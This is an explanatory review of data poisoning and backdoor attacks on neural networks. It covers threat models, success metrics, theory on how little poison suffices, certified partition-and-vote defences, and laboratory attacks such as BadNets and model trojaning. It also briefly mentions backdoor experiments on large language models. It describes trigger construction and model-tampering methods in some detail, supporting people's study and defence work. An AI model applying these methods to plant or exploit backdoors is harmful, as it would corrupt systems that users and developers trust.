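# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on neural networks, and how real the threat is

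## What poisoning and backdoors are, and what an attack needs to succeed

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger, such as a patch of pixels, a pair of glasses or a phrase. Some papers call a backdoor a Trojan. Poisoning is the best-known way to plant a backdoor, but there are others, and much poisoning does not involve backdoors. Both topics belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data. The field also covers evasion attacks, which alter an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong, without interfering with training.

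### How a classifier learns, and why its data are exposed

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. One built for road signs takes in a grid of pixel values and puts out a score for each class ("stop", "speed limit" and so on), and the class with the highest score is its answer. Between the pixels and the scores stand the network's parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers, written $\theta$. Nobody sets these by hand. The developer collects labelled examples, each a pair $(x_i, y_i)$ of an image and its correct class, and a training algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make the total error as small as it can:

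$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_{\theta}(x_i)$ is the list of scores for image $i$, and the loss $L$ grows as the score for the label $y_i$ falls. The sum has one term per example and does not account for where the example came from, so if an attacker contributes some of the examples, the algorithm fits them just as it fits the rest. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) writes the poisoned case as the same formula with the sum split in two, one part over the clean examples and one over the poisoned ones.

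How well a network can fit both parts depends on whether they conflict. Suppose the attacker relabels ordinary stop signs as speed limits. Those examples contradict thousands of correctly labelled stop signs, so accuracy falls. But if every mislabelled stop sign has a yellow square on it and no clean example does, the network can learn a separate rule for marked signs and still classify plain ones correctly. Large networks have enough spare capacity to do this. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, list this among the reasons deep learning is vulnerable, since a deep network can memorise odd examples with little loss of performance on normal ones.

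Developers gather data from web pages, open datasets and outside vendors, in quantities too large for anyone to inspect item by item. Supervised learning nevertheless assumes that the data are trustworthy and representative of the task. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) says poisoning matters because it undermines that assumption.

### What attackers try to achieve

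*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) surveys more than 100 papers and sorts attacks by their aim. It illustrates them with a classifier that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs. We can picture each image as a point, with a boundary between the two classes.

An availability attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. In the road-sign example, the attacker adds training points that rotate the boundary until ordinary stop signs fall on the speed-limit side. The crudest method is label flipping, which gives some images wrong labels without changing the images themselves. The attacker may have to mislabel a large percentage of the training set for this to work, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reserves the term "availability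 attack" for methods that perturb the entire training set and treats "indiscriminate poisoning" as separate, but the two have the same aim and most taxonomies group them together.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on one or a few chosen inputs without altering those inputs. For example, an attacker can make a model read one particular photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit while it still classifies other signs correctly. One way to do this is a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example keeps a label that looks correct to a person. In a clean-label technique called feature collision, the attacker slightly alters pictures of speed-limit signs until the network's internal representation of them is close to that of the target photograph. A person who checks the data still sees speed-limit signs labelled "speed limit". Training then draws the boundary to keep those pictures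 on the speed-limit side, and the target photograph ends up there with them.

To create a backdoor, the attacker puts a small sticker on some of the stop signs in the training set and labels those images "speed limit". This is the target label, the class that the attacker wants the model to output on command. The network learns to associate the sticker with that label, so it classifies a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign but still recognizes a plain stop sign. BadNets, the first backdoor attack by poisoning, demonstrated this in 2017. The attacker does not need to know in advance which sign they will want misclassified, but they must be able to put a sticker on it.

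Most of the literature is about poisoning that makes a model give wrong answers, but poisoning can have other aims. *Truth Serum* (2022), for instance, uses it to make a model reveal private information about other people's training records.

### The three numbers

Nearly every experiment reports a poison fraction, a clean accuracy and, for backdoors, an attack success rate. The poison fraction is the share of the training examples that the attacker controls. With $D_p$ for the poisoned examples and $D_c$ for the clean ones,

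$$\alpha = \frac{|D_p|}{|D_p| + |D_c|}$$

Take a training set of 50,000 images in ten classes of 5,000 each, and an attacker who poisons 500 of them. The poison fraction is 500/50,000, or 1%. (Had the attacker added 500 new images to 50,000 clean ones, it would be 500/50,500, or 0.99%.)

The poisoned fraction of the target class is much higher than this average, which is why Guo and colleagues also define a fraction within each class. If the attacker takes the 500 images from the nine other classes and relabels them as the target class, that class grows to 5,500 images, of which 9.1% are poisoned. In a clean-label backdoor attack, the 500 have to come from the target class's own 5,000 images, so 10% are poisoned. Someone who reviews only the target class will therefore find about one poisoned image in every ten or eleven, compared with one in a hundred across the whole dataset.

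Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of clean test images classified correctly}}{\text{number of clean test images}}$$

The attack success rate comes from test images to which the researchers have added the trigger, drawn from every class except the target class:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of triggered images classified as the target label}}{\text{number of triggered images}}$$

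To continue the example with made-up results, suppose the test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 per class. The poisoned model classifies 9,400 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The researchers then add the trigger to the 9,000 images outside the target class, and the model assigns 8,550 of these to the target label. The attack success rate is 8,550/9,000, or 95%. Images of the target class are excluded because a correct classifier would give them the target label even without a backdoor. If they were included, a perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would have an attack success rate of 10%.

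The 94% should be compared with the accuracy of the same network trained without poison. A drop from 94.2% would probably go unnoticed, but someone might notice a drop from 97%. For an availability attack, the drop in clean accuracy is the measure of success. Targeted poisoning of a single photograph either works or fails, so a success rate is meaningful only over many repetitions with different targets.

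### Three attackers

The threat model is the set of stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and can change. It covers how the attacker got the 500 images and whether the attacker needed them, which these numbers don't show.

The weakest attacker controls some of the data and nothing else. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), a recent backdoor method, assumes this kind of attacker, who contaminates a public dataset but has no control over the victim's training procedure, network architecture or finished parameters. In the version Guo and colleagues describe, the attacker posts poisoned images online as bait and waits for a developer to collect them. The developer can still catch the attack by inspecting the data or, later, the model.

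Attackers in this position may know a great deal about the system or almost nothing. Those who do not know the victim's network have to craft the poison against a substitute, and it may not work on the real one. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that existing availability attacks which use only the training data are weak and often fail against deep networks. A paper can therefore give the attacker very little control but still assume a lot of inside knowledge.

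A malicious trainer can do much more. If a company without enough computing power hands its dataset to an outside firm, that firm can poison the data, change the labels and choose a loss function that makes the backdoor easier to plant. The customer never sees what data the firm used. Someone who can tamper with the training code has similar power. The customer's main protection is to test the returned model on held-back data. Cinà and colleagues therefore rule out ordinary availability attacks by an outside trainer, because a model with poor accuracy would fail the test. They make an exception for "sponge" poisoning, which slows the model's answers down instead of making them wrong. A backdoored model passes the test because the held-back images do not contain the trigger.

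The model supplier publishes a finished network for others to download. The user did not commission the training or provide the data, and may not know who did. This distinguishes the supplier from the malicious trainer, though surveys often treat the two as one attacker. The supplier can also edit the parameters or the architecture directly, without poisoning any data. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) describes this as a danger to users who download a third party's model and use it unchanged.

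Many users fine-tune a supplied network, training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. In the setup that Cinà and colleagues describe, the user keeps the part of the network that turns images into internal features and trains only a new classification layer on top. Anything the supplier hid in the part that was kept is still there, but it is less certain to produce the answer the supplier wanted, because the layer that gives the answer is new.

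### Six conditions for a real attack

For a data-only attacker to do harm outside a laboratory, all of the following have to hold:

1. The poison gets into the training data.
2. It survives whatever filtering the developer applies.
3. It changes the model in the intended way.
4. The change survives later training and the checks before release.
5. The attacker can present the trigger, or the target input, to the deployed model.
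6. The result is worth what it cost.

Attackers can most easily poison training data that anyone may contribute to. *Mithridates* (2023), a study of how developers can audit their own training pipelines, considers it credible that an attacker controls part of the data, because developers train on crowd-sourced and social-media material, where one person can run many accounts. But the same platforms moderate what people post, and data collectors may cap how much they take from a single source. Moderation is fallible, but *Mithridates* argues that a large share of the data becomes difficult or expensive to corrupt. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for scoring the risk of such attacks, considers how often the owner retrains the model. Frequent retraining presumably gives an attacker more than one chance.

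Filtering forces an attacker to balance the strength of the attack against the risk of detection, because adding poisoned examples tends to increase both. Wrong labels are easy to spot, and Guo and colleagues observe that data-only attacks that use them usually assume no alert defender is checking the data. Clean-label attacks avoid this problem but, as Vassilev and colleagues note, typically need more poisoned examples, and filters that search for unusual examples work better when a relatively large fraction of the data is poisoned. Much of the research on backdoors investigates how far an attacker can achieve a strong effect while staying hidden.

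An attack success rate of 95% means that the trigger works 95% of the time, given that the poison is already in the training set and the trigger reaches the model intact. The rate is therefore evidence of whether the poison changes the model, but it is very little evidence of whether an attacker can meet those two conditions.

The change then has to last. Users may weaken a backdoor when they fine-tune a model or prune it (delete parameters to make it smaller and cheaper to run). Developers also usually test at least a model's accuracy before release. This test is a serious obstacle for availability attacks, which lower overall accuracy when they succeed, but a much smaller one for backdoors and targeted poisoning.

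Backdoors are hard to notice, but they require more of the attacker at test time. According to Vassilev and colleagues, they are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. Controlling the test data is easy if a service accepts uploaded files. It is harder on a road, where a sticker used as the trigger has to work through a camera, from various distances and angles and in various light. Targeted poisoning needs no trigger, but the target input has to turn up in something close to the form the attacker planned for. Cinà and colleagues warn that attacks designed around specific test images should not be expected to carry over to other images, even those of the same class. In an availability attack, the attacker doesn't have to do anything at test time.

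*Mithridates* treats the cost of an attack as roughly proportional to the number of corrupted training examples. The attacker in the example above pays for 500 images, whether they make up 1% or 0.001% of the training set. It is harder to compare a backdoor with other ways to reach the same end. Someone who can already feed altered inputs to a deployed model could try an evasion attack, which needs no access to training. A backdoor has to offer some advantage over that, such as a trigger that works on almost any input and can go unused for months.

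An attack needs all six conditions to hold, so it can be unlikely to succeed even if each condition is fairly likely. If each had an independent 50% chance, the attack would succeed one time in 64. That figure somewhat understates the threat, because attackers can try repeatedly and can pick victims for whom most of the conditions are easy to meet. The odds also depend on who is attacking. The malicious trainer does not have to get anything past the customer's data filters, and the model supplier needs only a user who trusts the download, not access to anyone's training data.

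Most experiments assume that the poison gets into the training data and test whether it changes the model. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* assumes that the attacker has access to a chosen fraction of the training set. The availability attacks that *Beyond Full Poisoning* reviews rely on the strong assumption that the attacker can alter every training example. This approach is sensible because researchers can determine in a laboratory whether a given amount of poison has an effect, but cannot easily determine whether anyone could have inserted it. However, it means that many experiments can succeed even if very few real attacks do.

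In his 2023 talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said that despite some 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, "there are almost no 'real' attacks". Those papers cover the whole field, including evasion attacks. He explained the gap by saying that research in the field often looks at an attack's potential impact and not at whether the attack is possible. But he also argued that poisoning very large web datasets is a practical threat.

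## What theory says about how little poison is enough

An experiment can show how many poisoned examples are enough for one network and one dataset. Theorists want to know how that number changes as the dataset grows or the trigger gets fainter, but they can usually calculate this only for models far simpler than deployed ones.

### How strong a trigger has to be

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives a "budget curve", which gives the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen attack success rate at each poison fraction. The paper models the data as a Gaussian mixture of two clouds of points with bell-shaped scatter, one cloud per class. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, moves those points a distance $a$ in a fixed direction (the trigger) and gives them the other class's label. The classes are equal in size, so $\pi = 1\%$ means the attacker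 controls 0.5% of the whole training set. We measure distances in units of the scatter within a class, and write $S$ for the distance from each cloud's centre to the midpoint between the two centres.

The model is a single artificial neuron with a quadratic term:

$$f(x) = w^{\top}x + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(u^{\top}x)^2 + c$$

The sign of $f(x)$ determines the class. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The quadratic term squares the input's position along one direction $u$, called the feature, so it responds strongly to unusually large values. Training chooses $w$, $\beta$ and $c$ to minimise the squared error.

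If $\beta$ is fixed at zero, only the linear part remains. This models a network that does not learn features, because training only reweights the features it started with. The poison tilts $w$ against the trigger direction by an amount proportional to $\pi a$. A triggered test point lies a distance $a$ along that direction, so its score shifts in proportion to $\pi a^2$. To keep that shift constant as $\pi$ falls, the attacker has to raise $a$ in proportion to $\pi^{-1/2}$.

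With feature learning, $u$ aligns with the trigger, and the poison gives the quadratic term a coefficient $\beta$ proportional to $\pi a^2$. At a triggered point the squared feature is about $a^2$, so the score shifts by an amount proportional to $\pi a^4$. The required strength therefore grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ as $\pi$ shrinks.

If the attacker has 100 times less poison, the trigger must be $100^{1/2} = 10$ times stronger without feature learning, but $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times stronger with it.

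For a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, and a small $\pi$, the attack success rates are

$$\text{linear: } \Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi a^2}{2+\pi a^2}\right) \qquad \text{feature learning: } \Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi a^4}{4+\pi a^4}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take $S = 1.5$, which gives a clean accuracy of 93%, and an attacker who wants a 60% success rate. At $\pi = 1\%$ the linear model requires a trigger of strength 13.5, and the feature-learning model one of 4.4. At $\pi = 0.01\%$ the figures are 135 and 13.8. None of these triggers is small, since the centres of the two classes are only 3 units apart, but in a large image the shift can be spread across thousands of pixels.

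Clean accuracy hardly changes in either case, because the poison makes the model slightly worse on one class and better on the other by almost the same amount, leaving a net change of order $\pi^2$. The attack's success rate has a ceiling, because ordinary scatter keeps some triggered points on the correct side of the decision boundary however strong the trigger is. The ceiling is too high to help defenders much, since for small $\pi$ it is $\Phi\big((1+S^2)/S\big)$, which is 98.5% in the example and at least 97.7% for any $S$.

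Strength here is relative to the clean data's scatter in the direction of the trigger. The same change in pixel values therefore goes further in a direction where clean images hardly vary. (Seddik and Seddik's commentary states the opposite, but this is what their formula implies.)

The analysis assumes the feature direction that best matches the trigger, but a real network has to learn its direction. When Seddik and Seddik had the direction learned in training, with $\pi$ at 10%, its overlap with the trigger was 95% of the maximum for a trigger of strength 4 and 64% for one of strength 16. The success rate stayed within three percentage points of the best possible for any direction. The law that requires less poison still applies if the overlap exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$, which is 32% at $\pi = 1\%$ and 10% at $\pi = 0.01\%$. A random direction in an image of 3,072 numbers typically has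 an overlap of about 2%, so a feature that is never adapted in training would miss the trigger.

Seddik and Seddik checked the curves on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from three standard image datasets: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 and −1/2 in every case. For the image datasets, however, they estimated the average and scatter of the classes and trained on 10,000 points drawn from normal distributions with those values, rather than on the images themselves. The test confirms that finite samples follow the formula, but it is weak evidence that real images do. They also varied $\pi$ only from 1% to 36%, so anything the curve implies about a few poisoned examples per million is extrapolation.

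One comparison on MNIST makes the effect of feature learning look larger than it should. With $\pi = 1\%$ and the weakest trigger in the table, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. But clean accuracy was also 97% with feature learning and 85% without, although the theory predicts no difference, so something besides the backdoor separates the two models. A more general check supports the direction of the effect. At every poison fraction tried, a neural network needed a weaker trigger when its features could change during training than when they were frozen.

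Seddik and Seddik propose that their result explains the finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents can backdoor language models of very different sizes. But in their formula, 100 times more clean data still requires a trigger 3.2 times stronger.

### A single poisoned example

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough if the attacker can make it large. Earlier one-example proofs assumed an attacker who knew every training example or the exact distribution they came from. This attacker needs to know only the number of training examples $n$, the length $R$ of the largest one (treating each as a list of numbers), the model's architecture, the training method and its settings, and the range of the model's outputs.

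The attacker picks a random direction and places one example $x_p$ far out along it, with the target label. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every clean example. Let $\tau$ be the largest cosine between $x_p$ and any clean example, and $r$ the length of $x_p$. In a linear classifier, the poisoned example pushes up its own score in proportion to $r^2$, while the clean examples together can push it down by at most a multiple of $n\tau R\,r$. Since $r^2$ grows faster than $r$, the poison wins once

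$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

where $C$ is a training setting that controls how heavily errors count. The trained model then gives $x_p$ a score of at least 1. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds $B$ times $x_p$ to a test input, where $B$ is the largest score, positive or negative, that the model can give a clean input. The clean part contributes no less than $-B$ and the trigger contributes at least $B$, so the total cannot be negative and the model gives the target label.

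For 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, all the cosines will be below about 0.09 with a probability of 97%. The formula then requires the poisoned example's size, $r$, to be about 4,500 times the length of the largest clean image. Any filter that checked for size would remove the example. But the formula assumes the worst case for the attacker, in which every clean example counteracts the poison as much as possible.

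Peinemann and colleagues found that much smaller examples worked in practice. They tested seven datasets, including spam and phishing detection, voice measurements from patients with Parkinson's disease, MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the classification tasks, one poisoned example was enough to make the model give the target label to every triggered test input, with at most a modest drop in clean accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image. The trigger had to be about four times that length, so an ordinary image file probably could not hold it, because pixel values have a maximum.

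The required length falls sharply if clean data never vary in some direction, for example because one pixel is always black. It is then $1/\sqrt{C}$, or 1 when $C = 1$, however many clean examples there are. A linear model poisoned this way behaves exactly like the clean one on clean data. Peinemann and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work by Wang and colleagues, in which backdoors for normally distributed data are most successful in the direction of smallest variance. Developers can prevent the simplest version of this attack by deleting input features that never change.

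The proof also covers ReLU networks with any number of layers, in which each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. It requires very wide layers, weights that stay near their random starting values, and units without a bias (a constant added to a unit's input). Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so a large enough multiple of the trigger outweighs everything else. Many practical networks have biases or rescale signals between layers, and either breaks this proportionality. The attacker also has to know how quickly the network's output can change near $x_p$. Very wide networks whose weights barely move learn features least, so the theorem does not cover the kind of learning that Seddik and Seddik find most favourable to attackers.

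Peinemann and colleagues proved that a model is not safe just because few of its training examples are poisoned. They did not prove that one poisoned example would work against a deployed system, and they did not study whether a defender would notice the poison.

### Spare capacity and natural triggers

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) shows that whether a type of model can hold a backdoor at all depends on its memorisation capacity. This is roughly the number of extra sets of inputs, irrelevant to the real task, that the model can memorise while still classifying the real task's inputs correctly. Only sets that an attacker can produce by adding a trigger count. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor attack meeting the paper's definition can succeed. If it is above zero, a successful attack exists, and a capacity of $k$ lets an attacker plant $k$ backdoors with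 different triggers at once.

A simple case is a pixel that is black in every clean image. A linear classifier can put any weight on that pixel without changing how it classifies clean images, so an attacker can use the weight to create a backdoor.

Large neural networks easily meet this condition, but it reveals little about how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. According to Peinemann and colleagues, Manoj and Blum's guarantee for linear classifiers requires on the order of $(d + 1 + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ poisoned examples, regardless of the dataset's size. Here $d$ is the number of input values, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the attacker will tolerate and $\delta$ is the chance of failure. For an image of 3,072 numbers, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, that is around 60,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, which is more than the 50,000 training images in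 CIFAR-10.

In some cases the attacker needs no poison. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a tennis ball already works as a trigger in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Adding one to a photograph can change the model's answer even though nobody tampered with the data. They also describe a planted trigger that looks natural, a hat that makes the model more likely to answer "cat" when added to any picture.

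"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" concludes that a backdoor trigger cannot be told apart from a natural feature without strong assumptions about the data. A photo of a cat in a hat, for example, might be poisoned or ordinary. This rules out a filter that works against every possible trigger, but practical detectors all make assumptions, and they can still work when those assumptions fit the attack. Natural-looking triggers also have a drawback for the attacker, because ordinary images may activate the backdoor by accident.

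### Undetectable backdoors need more than poisoned data

The strongest result in the attacker's favour is for an attacker who trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that such an attacker can use a digital signature scheme, in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can produce one, to add a backdoor to any model. In outline, the altered model gives the attacker's answer if the input carries a valid signature and otherwise behaves normally. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

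An auditor who could read the code, rather than only query the model, might spot the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction, for a family of methods that learn from randomly generated features. The trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even given the weights and the training data. Anyone who pays an outside firm to train a model may therefore be unable to find a backdoor by auditing the result.

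Someone who only supplies data cannot do this, at least not in full. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If ordinary training can learn the rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning fails. A secret key does not help the attacker, because it reaches the weights only through the same labels.

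Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that both depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together. When recovering the key meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The theorem offers defenders only limited reassurance. They need full access to the model and a set of inputs already marked as triggering the backdoor or not, which might come from deliberate testing or an investigation after an attack. The theorem concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, so it does not guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor. It also does not cover an attacker who optimises the poisoned inputs to carry extra information about the rule.

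### Guarantees for defenders

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack up to a stated size, even one not yet invented, can do a stated kind of harm. An early example is *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017). According to *Deep Partition Aggregation* by Levine and Feizi (2020), it guarantees a minimum average accuracy when an attacker adds poisoned examples, provided the clean training data and test data come from the same distribution. This guarantee is useful against availability attacks but offers little against targeted poisoning or backdoors.

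Levine and Feizi's method gives a guarantee for each input. They split the training set into separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding an example changes one part and at most one vote.

Suppose there are 250 models, and for some image 150 vote "stop sign", 60 vote "speed limit" and the other 40 are split among other classes. The best an inserted example can do for the attacker is to turn one "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the gap of 90 by two. After 44 insertions the count is at worst 106 to 104, and "stop sign" still wins. A 45th makes it 105 to 105, and the method settles ties in favour of whichever class comes first in its numbering. The guaranteed number is therefore

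$$\left\lfloor \frac{150 - (60 + 1)}{2} \right\rfloor = 44$$

if "speed limit" comes first, and 45 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, since it removes the old version from one part and may add the new one to another. The same vote therefore withstands only 22 altered examples.

The guarantee does not depend on what the poison looks like. The enormous example in Peinemann and colleagues' proof could corrupt only one model out of 250, like a normal-sized example. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. Defenders do not need to know which examples are poisoned. If the attacker made no more than the certified number of changes, the vote gives the same answer as it would have with clean data,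 though that answer may still be wrong.

Accuracy falls because each model learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi report these results. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified. GTSRB is a set of German road signs.

| Dataset | Models | Training examples per model | Clean accuracy | Median certified changes |
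|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 780 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | about 390 | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | none |

A typical vote is closer than 150 to 60. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, the typical certificate covers five insertions, or 0.01% of the training set, and accuracy is 56%, which few developers would accept. Using more models makes the results on CIFAR-10 worse, because the individual models become too weak to agree. Even a unanimous vote of 250 could not certify more than 125 changes, well short of the 500 images in a 1% poison fraction.

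If the attacker can change labels but not images, the defense works much better, because the models can learn their features from all the images without using labels. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, this version reached 90.33% accuracy and tolerated a median of 124 label changes.

The extra computation is more manageable. Each of the 250 CIFAR-10 models took 0.58 minutes to train on one graphics processor, about two and a half hours in total, and the models can train in parallel. Prediction is the larger burden because every model must run on every input. Wang and Feizi reduced this burden by making the models narrower as their number grew. On a version of ImageNet with small images, training 16 such models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for one full-sized model, but classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15. With 16 models, predictions can be certified against at most eight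 changes among 1.28 million training images.

Better engineering may not improve these figures much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by reusing each example in several models, but *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on what any defence can achieve. If it is right, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of that limit for large problems, provided it uses the learning method that needs the least data. The main way to get stronger guarantees would then be to learn from fewer examples.

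### Which of the six conditions theory addresses

These results mostly concern the third condition, whether poison changes the model as intended once it is in the training set. They assume the poison gets in, although fewer examples should be easier to insert. Khaddaj and colleagues rule out a universal detector but do not show that any particular attack would get past the filters developers use.

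Theory covers half of the fourth condition. The backdoored model that Seddik and Seddik analyse would pass an accuracy test before release, but neither they nor Peinemann and colleagues study how later fine-tuning affects the backdoor.

The attack proofs also assume that the attacker can add exactly the right trigger to a test input. The budget curve suggests that this gets harder as the attacker uses less poison, because the trigger must be stronger and is therefore harder to hide or to fit within the range of a real input. The theorems also do not establish whether the attack is worth the effort, because they cover only the number of examples and the strength of the trigger, without comparing the effort to that of an evasion attack or another way to achieve the same goal.

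## Laboratory attacks on image classifiers

Researchers first built backdoors into deep image classifiers in 2017, in experiments where the attacker controlled all of training. In later experiments the attacker controlled less and less, and eventually only a few correctly labelled pictures in somebody else's dataset.

### BadNets and the malicious trainer

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) mainly studies a malicious trainer who can change the data, training settings and parameters at will but must keep the customer's network architecture. Without that restriction, the trainer could simply attach a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. The experiments test whether one ordinary network can learn both to classify images and to respond to the trigger.

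The first tests used MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. Gu and colleagues copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed their labels, and trained a network on the copies and the originals together. In one version, the trigger was meant to make the network classify one particular digit as another, and they tried all 90 pairs. The error on clean digits, normally about 0.5%, rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave more than 99.9% of triggered digits the attacker's chosen label.

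In a second version of the attack, the trigger raised the answer by one, so that a 3 with the trigger was classified as a 4 and a 4 as a 5. The network could not do this by linking the trigger to a single class, because it still had to recognise the digit. It gave the attacker's intended answer for more than 99% of triggered images, and its error rate on clean images was no higher than that of a network trained on unpoisoned data.

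Gu and colleagues report that the attack worked with a poison fraction of 10%, far more than later attacks need. In some runs, training converged only after they adjusted the step size and the number of images per step, which a malicious trainer can do but someone who only supplies data cannot.

They then attacked a detector that finds road signs in photographs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They digitally pasted triggers about the size of a Post-it note onto stop signs and relabelled those signs as speed limits. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower.

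| Trigger | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The average accuracy would probably satisfy a customer, but checking each class separately would give them a better chance of noticing a problem, because accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 points with the bomb trigger.

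Gu and colleagues tested the backdoor on a real stop sign near their office by sticking a yellow Post-it note on it and photographing the result. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a network trained on images with digitally added squares can respond to a physical one, but the test used only one photograph of one sign.

The last test was of whether a backdoor planted by a model's supplier survives when a user adapts the model to a new task. The user downloads the backdoored network for American signs and adapts it to Swedish ones, keeping the layers that extract features and training the three layers after them from scratch on clean data. The adapted network classified 74.9% of Swedish signs correctly without the trigger and 61.6% with it. A network adapted from a clean model scored 72.7% and 70.2% respectively.

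The adapted network was still sensitive to the trigger, although this test counted any wrong answer as a successful attack, not just one chosen by the attacker. To show that the supplier could strengthen the effect in advance, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplied their incoming weights by 20. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs then dropped to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean ones also fell, to 68.3%.

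### Altering a finished model

An attacker who wants to tamper with a published model usually does not have its training data. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, showed how to tamper with a model without that data. Their attacker downloads a model, modifies it and publishes the result as though it were the original or an improvement.

The attacker computes a trigger to which the model is already sensitive. They first pick a region of the image for the trigger, such as the outline of a logo, and a well-connected neuron in an inner layer. They then apply gradient descent, which normally adjusts a network's weights, to the pixels in that region until the neuron responds strongly. In one example, the neuron's response was 0.1 to a plain logo and 10 to the adjusted, multicoloured one.

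Next, the attacker makes substitutes for the missing training data. Starting from an average of many faces, the attacker adjusts the pixels until the model identifies the image as a particular person with very high confidence, and repeats this for everyone the model can recognise. The resulting images rarely look like those people, but they can replace the real photos in training. Finally, the attacker retrains the later layers on two copies of each substitute, one unaltered with its own label and one with the trigger and the target label.

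Liu and colleagues tried this on face recognition, age estimation, speech recognition, classifying sentences as positive or negative, and driving in a simulator. On average, triggered inputs produced the planted answer 96.58% of the time with data from the original sets and 97.15% with data from elsewhere, while the error on ordinary inputs rose by 2.35 percentage points. They ran the attack on a laptop, and it took minutes to hours.

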